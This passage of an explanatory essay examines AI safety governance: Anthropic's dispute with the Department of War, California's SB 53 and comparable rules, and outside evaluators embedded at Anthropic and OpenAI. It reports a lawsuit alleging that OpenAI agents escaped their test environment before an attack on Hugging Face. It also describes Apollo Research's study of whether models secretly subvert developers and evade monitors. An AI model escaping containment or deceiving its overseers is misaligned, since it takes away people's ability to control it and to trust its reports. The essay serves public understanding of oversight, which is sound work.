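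Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate", which appears alongside words like "sabotage" in the statute, as requiring subversive and deceptive acts. Anthropic had enforced its restrictions openly. She warned that under the majority's reading, any replacement supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

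Both rulings still applied in late November. Lin's injunction blocked the designation under the 2010 law and related measures, but the department could exclude Claude from its own contracts under the 2018 law, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Other federal agencies could still buy it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought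 a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department just as the department's relationship with Anthropic broke down. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on "safety theater", and accused both of lying about it. Amodei's company competes with OpenAI and had just lost the department as a customer. Lin's order quotes Amodei's memo but does not set out OpenAI's terms.

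Hegseth's January instruction suggests that OpenAI accepted some form of "any lawful use" clause. If so, OpenAI allowed every lawful use in the contract and relied on a technical layer for any further limit. Anthropic, by contrast, wanted a contract that prohibited two uses even where they were lawful, but it had no technical means of enforcing the bans.

OpenAI's layer could be the stronger protection if OpenAI controls it and it blocks some lawful uses. Amodei's description would be fair if the department can switch the layer off, or if the layer only blocks what the law already forbids. Settling the argument would require the contract's wording, a description of what the layer blocks, and the name of whoever can change its settings. The docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that some employees of OpenAI and Google supported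 Anthropic in court in a personal capacity.

### A clause, a refusal or a law

A ban on mass surveillance could take the form of a contract clause, a refusal trained into the model, or a law.

| Form | Who can change it | Who can see a breach | What remedy exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clause | Both parties together, though a powerful customer can demand a change | The customer, and the supplier only if it can see how the customer uses the product | The supplier can end the contract or sue; the people under surveillance usually can't enforce it |
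| Trained refusal | The developer, in its next model, or anyone able to retrain the weights | Users see refusals, but only people with access to the records can find a successful jailbreak | The developer can repair or replace the model |
| Law | The legislature, while courts and agencies influence how it applies | Inspectors, courts and legislators, if secrecy rules let them look | Court orders, penalties or loss of funding, if the law provides for them |

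Anthropic's clause was weakest on detecting violations. It bound a named party, the department, to avoid two uses, but nobody outside the department could tell whether it was complying. A right to audit would have helped, though a military customer would probably resist giving a supplier access to secret operations.

A trained refusal can stop a use before it happens, but it can depend only on the information the model is given, and an analyst with a warrant might type the same request as one without. A law can make the use depend on a warrant and can also bind the department whichever supplier it uses. If Anthropic's clause is the only limit, the department can avoid it by buying another supplier's model.

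### Who should set the limits

Anthropic's best argument for setting limits is that a developer knows how its product fails. Amodei presented the proposed terms as reflecting knowledge of Claude's behaviour, not as second-guessing military decisions. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier. A company can reasonably decline to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe, just as a manufacturer can refuse to certify a ladder as scaffolding. If the law is out of date, a contract may be the only limit until legislators act.

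The case against letting Anthropic set such limits is that voters did not choose its executives and can't remove them. Hegseth objected to giving any supplier "veto power" over the department. This matters more when only a few companies make the best models, because their private rules can then affect national policy. Another company might use the same power in ways Anthropic's supporters would hate, such as refusing to let the military use its models to defend a country the company's founder dislikes. Delay also matters in war. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that when the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed the financial harm to one company against judges managing the department's AI supply "during an active military conflict".

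Anthropic's argument is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. As Claude's developer, it has relevant evidence about whether Claude can reliably tell a soldier from a civilian, which is partly a technical question. How much surveillance a democracy should accept is mainly a political question. But elected authority includes Congress as well as the president and his appointees, and Hegseth's "any lawful use" rule came from a departmental memorandum. So someone who wants elected representatives to decide could reject Anthropic's bans and still want Congress to set its own limits.

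The principle that elected authorities should decide also justifies only part of what the government did. It is a good reason for the department to buy from a company that accepts its terms, but not for a contractor to stop using Claude for unrelated commercial work.

In his October reply to Calvin, which thezvi reproduces, Amodei cited the events of February as a stand that could have seriously damaged Anthropic's future. That is good evidence that the company meant what it said, but it doesn't show that the rule was good, because people also make sacrifices for bad rules.

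### Three political uses of the word

In September 2026 Trump rejected calls for AI guardrails and said the only one needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, 2026). In November Amodei wrote that part of Anthropic's purpose was "advocating carefully for appropriate societal guardrails". Legislators also use the word to promote bills, as in this invented example, "Congress must pass the Example Act to put guardrails on military AI." From 1 January 2028, the imaginary bill would forbid the department to let an AI system fire on a person without an officer's approval. An inspector general would report breaches to Congress within 30 days, and any system involved would lose its funding.

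The table applies the six questions for safety statements to each.

| Question | Trump's remark | Amodei's "societal guardrails" | The invented bill, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | Nobody | Society in general; Anthropic only advocates | The Department of Defense |
| What triggers the duty? | Nothing | Nothing | An AI system is about to fire on a person |
| What must that party do? | Use good judgement, presumably | Unstated in the phrase itself | Get an officer's approval |
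| By when? | No date | No date | Before firing, from 1 January 2028 |
| Who checks? | Nobody named | Nobody named | The inspector general |
| What follows on failure? | Nothing beyond the usual political and legal checks | Nothing | A report to Congress and loss of funding |

Trump's remark still expresses the position that a capable leader should decide case by case instead of following rules made in advance. This is faster, and rules can be badly out of date when a crisis comes. But the protection then depends entirely on who holds the office, so it offers nothing to someone who distrusts the current president or the next one.

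Amodei's phrase alone doesn't commit anyone to anything, but later in the same essay he proposes five principles for legislation, including risk assessments and outside testing. The questions are better suited to those proposals, which are much more specific.

Without the bill behind it, the senator's sentence would be as empty as the other two, and the bill binds nobody until Congress passes it. Readers also need to check what a bill would remove. Calvin objected that a draft bill from Anthropic would override significant parts of state law, so a politician could truthfully say that the draft added guardrails without mentioning the ones it removed.

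## Checking the promises from outside: law, reviewers and the record

A company that breaks its own scaling policy usually answers only to its board, staff and critics, but a law can make it answer to a court as well. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Mondaq's *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models* (2025) describes it as the first state law written specifically for the development of frontier AI.

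### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The strictest duties apply to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Nothing in the law limits it to companies based in California. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a large developer has to:

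- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including its thresholds and safeguards, and review it at least once a year;
- publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model before deploying it, with the results of safety assessments;
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
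- send the same office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule;
- give employees a way to report risks, without retaliating against those who do.

The summaries on internal use are confidential. State officials may therefore learn about a dangerous internal model that the public cannot yet read about.

Large developers must also comply with the frameworks they publish. Suppose Example Labs writes in its framework that outside experts will test every new model for two weeks, then releases one after three days of testing. Only California's attorney general can sue over the broken promise, and a court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Employees can still sue over retaliation.

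Example Labs could avoid this by first changing "two weeks" to "three days". SB 53 allows such changes, but a developer that makes a material change must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. A promise therefore binds a company only until the company withdraws it, and the public may not learn of the withdrawal for almost a month. Anthropic's RSP is stricter on this point because it commits the company to publishing any new version by the day that version takes effect.

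The maximum penalty of $1 million is small for companies of this size. It is 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and 0.002% for one that takes in $50 billion. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. They also exempted misleading statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A lawsuit might still harm a company far more through lost reputation than through penalties.

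Finding out about a breach is the harder problem. An earlier version of the bill, which the California State Assembly also analysed, would have required yearly third-party audits from 2030. AI News reports that legislators removed this requirement in September 2025. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement now depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This is a serious weakness because many of the promises concern work that only employees can see.

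Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that the law only makes companies disclose their intentions. It does not forbid deploying a dangerous model or require particular safeguards. A developer could comply by publishing an undemanding framework and following it. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited some deployments and created a regulatory board, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

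Vague wording can make a promise hard to enforce even when a breach would be visible. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The group read OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards against misaligned behaviour for any model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to cover only models that could also act autonomously over long periods. A court would first have to decide what OpenAI had promised.

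### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he is suing for public nuisance and violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law. Both grounds long predate SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their test environment, and he counts 80 known incidents. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment.

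The older laws may offer more than SB 53 does. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He also argues that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive. If the court agrees, companies will have to treat even voluntary safety statements as legally risky.

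These are still allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to its published technical reports and strengthened safeguards. If every lab has the problem, that strengthens the case for a rule covering them all, but OpenAI could still be liable for how it ran its own tests.

The attack also shows how high the legal threshold for catastrophe is. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, acknowledged that the company's draft federal bill took its risk thresholds from California law. thezvi objects that an attack like the one on Hugging Face would not meet those thresholds, which require 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 has a separate category for a model that deceives its developer to subvert safety controls, but only if the deception demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

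### New York and the European Union

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison that runs to June 2026, finds that states have passed laws that resemble what the industry already does, while most of the more demanding bills have failed. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is close to SB 53. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory.

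| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Publish a framework and follow it; report on each new model | Publish a framework and follow it | Give the EU's AI Office a framework and a report on each model; arrange outside evaluations in many cases |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
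| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | AI Act duties from August 2025; power to fine from August 2026 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcement | The state's main case, against OpenAI, rests on other laws | None possible before 2027 | The European Commission enforces the AI Act |

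For a company with revenue of $50 billion, a European fine of 3% would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. European officials also receive the company's documents directly, whereas California relies mostly on what the developer chooses to post on its website. But a company that refuses to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, can try to show compliance another way.

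### Anthropic's compliance framework and its RSP

SB 53 requires a company to follow its "frontier AI framework", so it matters which document the company gives that name. On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to publish its plan for complying with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan was a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and Anthropic kept the RSP as a separate document.

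According to Anthropic, its compliance framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, as well as cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. It also covers how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents. The framework is therefore broader in scope than the RSP, whose table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks. The RSP, however, includes Risk Reports, outside reviews and duties to delay.

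Nathan Calvin's complaint about internal deployment, mentioned earlier, is part of a broader criticism that the legally binding document is the weaker one. Suppose, for example, that Anthropic let seven months pass between Risk Reports. That would break the RSP's six-month limit, but California could penalise the company for failing to follow its framework only if the framework contained the same limit.

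According to thezvi's summary of his reply to Calvin, Amodei defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility. He added that Anthropic had played a key role in passing SB 53, when doing so was politically risky, and had argued for a stronger version. In the RSP, Anthropic says it also wants to keep the policy focused on the measures that matter most for catastrophic risk and not expand it to meet every legal obligation.

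The need to revise a framework is a weak argument for flexibility, since SB 53 lets a company change its framework as long as it publishes the change and a reason. A better argument is that flexibility lets companies set ambitious goals. If every missed goal could lead to a penalty, lawyers would advise the company to set easy goals or none, and the public would learn less.

That still doesn't explain why the firm procedural promises should stay outside the binding document. Anthropic could copy the reporting interval, the yearly compliance review and the rules for outside reviewers into the compliance framework without making any research goal enforceable. It already calls these commitments, and putting them under SB 53 would show that it meant them. This would add little burden as long as Anthropic kept them.

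### How outside review works

Prosecutors and journalists cannot judge most technical claims in a Risk Report, so outside experts need to supplement the laws. Under version 3.4 of the RSP, Anthropic selects reviewers after consulting its board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. Reviewers need experience in testing for dangerous capabilities, including knowledge of how tests can mislead. They should also have reasons to be candid, so Anthropic rules out teams whose income, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

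The rules on conflicts of interest are more exact. The reviewing organisation, the people who carry out the review and their superiors cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. Relatives, partners and housemates of Anthropic employees can't take part either.

Within a week of giving a Risk Report to its board and the trust, Anthropic sends it to the reviewers. They see every section between them, with cuts only where the law forbids disclosure or where sharing would endanger Anthropic's legal rights. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, covering:

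- whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks;
- how strong its reasoning is, and where the reviewers disagree;
- what would reduce the risks further;
- whether the cuts in the public version are justified, and whether any of them bear on a disagreement.

Reviewers must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. These are good rules. Their main weakness is that reviewers receive the report only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished before the board sees a report, and may later require this. The public may wait longer than 30 days for a review. METR published its review of the automated-research section of the February 2026 Risk Report on 8 May, more than two months later.

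The rules also apply only when a review takes place. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust has been able to request a review since April 2026 but had not done so for the August report. Thezvi thinks it should next time.

### Who pays the reviewer, and who can silence it

METR has reviewed more of this work than any other outside group mentioned here, so it is a useful test of how independent an outside reviewer can be. It takes no payment for its assessments, and its money comes from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. But it still needs the companies to give it access.

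This is a better arrangement than in accounting, where the audited company pays the auditor. Reviewers still face a subtler pressure, since a company may not readmit one that embarrasses it. METR's criticism of Anthropic's February Risk Report suggests that METR can resist this pressure, and Anthropic did let it return.

METR also discloses how much a company's cuts affected its conclusions. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, with exceptions noted in the text, the companies removed nothing important to the conclusions. For the November assessment of Anthropic, METR stated that the company had removed material important to the conclusions. Readers can tell from these disclosures that outsiders can check the pilot study more fully than the November assessment.

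On 14 October 2026, METR proposed general terms for outside evaluations. It said developers should allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and evaluators should be open about redactions and limits on their access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Private interviews matter because an employee is less likely to contradict the company while a manager listens.

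### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for months and can notice things no one thought to put in a report. Amodei wanted evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence".

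As late as 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared leaks of trade secrets. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Anthropic said this account did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports.

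Anthropic had reached an agreement with METR by 15 October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The six have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that they are kept separate even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

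Anthropic can't veto what the embedded team publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that both sides defined in advance, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. In the November assessment, by contrast, Anthropic could cut any nonpublic information. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described that project as separate from the embedded team, so the assessment's heavy redactions don't show how the new terms will work.

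Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluators, and METR alone is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without Anthropic's permission, subject to redactions. Those in the lowest tier receive less information and need permission to publish. SecureBio is in the lowest tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report.

A trial period is understandable when a company doesn't yet know whether it can trust an evaluator with its secrets. But a lowest-tier report is like a reference letter that its subject has read and approved. Its criticisms are more credible than its praise, since Anthropic had an incentive to remove the criticisms and didn't.

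Anthropic's conditions for evaluators include economic and operational independence from the company, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Faculty, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic announced, fits that condition badly. It is an AI business owned by Accenture, and Tom's Hardware reports that Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least a billion dollars to developing new safeguards together. Accenture may have no shares in Anthropic, and Faculty may do excellent work, but a commitment that large gives Accenture a reason to keep Anthropic happy.

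Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, where examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that large banks have whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure, and argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He sells security services, so he has an interest in larger audits, but six people can't follow the work of thousands and also run their own tests.

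METR also has less power than bank examiners, who work for a regulator that can order a bank to stop doing something and whom the bank can't dismiss. Anthropic chose METR, which can only publish. Anthropic's draft federal bill would have given evaluators more influence by letting the Commerce Department use an independent evaluator's assessment to support a request that a court block a dangerous model. thezvi objected that the lab would pick the evaluator, who would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company. Cimino conceded that Anthropic was still considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a company looks for the most lenient reviewer.

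### OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November 2026, the day California sued it. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and considers all four good choices. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training. Apollo will spend four months, with a team of six, investigating whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice.

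Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The design is sensible because each claim could turn out to be false. Apollo will publish two reports, including the questions it could not assess.

Apollo works under stricter terms on evidence at OpenAI than METR does at Anthropic. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even when it is the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

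Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitoring system for a weekend. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report the incident. If the logs are missing too, it can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule reasonably protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings, but it works worst for the incidents that leave the fewest records, which may be the ones that most need outside review.

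| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal tools, much like a risk assessment employee | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers, depending on the assessment |
| Possible redactions | Narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, including supporting evidence |
| What staff say | Free exchange outside the excluded subjects | Publishable only with OpenAI's attestation or independent proof |
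| Disagreement over redactions | METR may say whether it finds them justified | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise, because access to selected resources is not access like an employee's. He also notices that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling a White House accord and didn't mention the promise. The criticism is fair on the published terms. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it could still widen the access.

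### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the companies as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

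It does not explain how companies should carry out the independent assessments, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which cites Reuters. A company could therefore satisfy it with six embedded experts or with a consultant who reads a summary. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for fully independent assessments, broad access to models, and protection for evaluators against company retaliation.

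The accord still has some value. It covers Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which had made no promise like Anthropic's, and it gave OpenAI a public reason to sign its agreements in November. Signatories would also find it awkward to refuse outside assessment altogether. But SB 53, despite its weaknesses, lists duties, sets a deadline for each and has an official who can sue. By those standards, the accord is closer to the promises companies made to the previous administration than to SB 53.

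### What became of earlier promises

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including testing models before release, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on the models' abilities and limits. Nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the eight commitments into a detailed scoring scheme and grades the 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed.

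OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

One objection is that a company may score low because it disclosed little, even if it kept its promises. A company with excellent security and a policy of never discussing it would get zero. The objection is strongest for the security of model weights, since a detailed description of a company's defences could help a thief. It is weaker for public reporting, where the promise was to disclose.

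The companies had promised to publish reports on all significant new public models, but they had not said when. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published its safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card at all, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*. Google's defenders could answer that publishing later did not break the promise. OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. SB 53 now requires companies to publish the report by the time of deployment for the models it covers.

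The companies that signed the Seoul commitments of May 2024, which Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53* likens to the duties in SB 53, agreed to publish their frameworks by the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. Ten months after that deadline, METR counted twelve published policies, compared with 20 signatories.

The number of published documents is easy to verify but is a poor measure of their quality. The signatories had also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. Some of the published policies contain no such thresholds. Anthropic's does, but since version 3.0 of the RSP, the company's duty to hold back has depended on competitors, which is hard to reconcile with "at all". No one is responsible for deciding whether this breaks the Seoul promise.

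### Ratings by the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, gives AI companies letter grades for safety. For the winter 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, independent experts assessed eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, using public material and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. None of the other five did better than a D. No company got more than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

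The grades depend heavily on the experts' judgement of how much safety is enough. Someone who thinks existential catastrophe very unlikely would give that area less weight and raise most of the grades. The institute's campaigning is another reason for caution. But its indicators and evidence are public, so a sceptical reader can ignore the letter grades and use the underlying comparison.

SaferAI, which Siméon Campos runs, rates the written policies. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A policy that combined the best parts of all twelve would have scored 52%, so the companies could improve their policies considerably by adopting parts of one another's.

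The main objection is that SaferAI grades companies on their written policies. A company could raise its score by writing a better policy and ignoring it, while a company with careful engineers would score badly if its document was poor. The criteria also reflect Campos's view that developers should set numerical limits on risk, which most developers consider premature, so the low scores partly reflect disagreement over such limits.

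OpenAI's 83% on the White House commitments is compatible with its C+ and with a score of at most 35% from SaferAI, because the White House promises were modest. A company could keep most of them and still fall far short of what the institute's experts or a nuclear engineer would expect. All three ratings predate Anthropic's version 3.0, the incidents of summer 2026 and the arrival of embedded evaluators, so they don't cover how the companies have behaved since.
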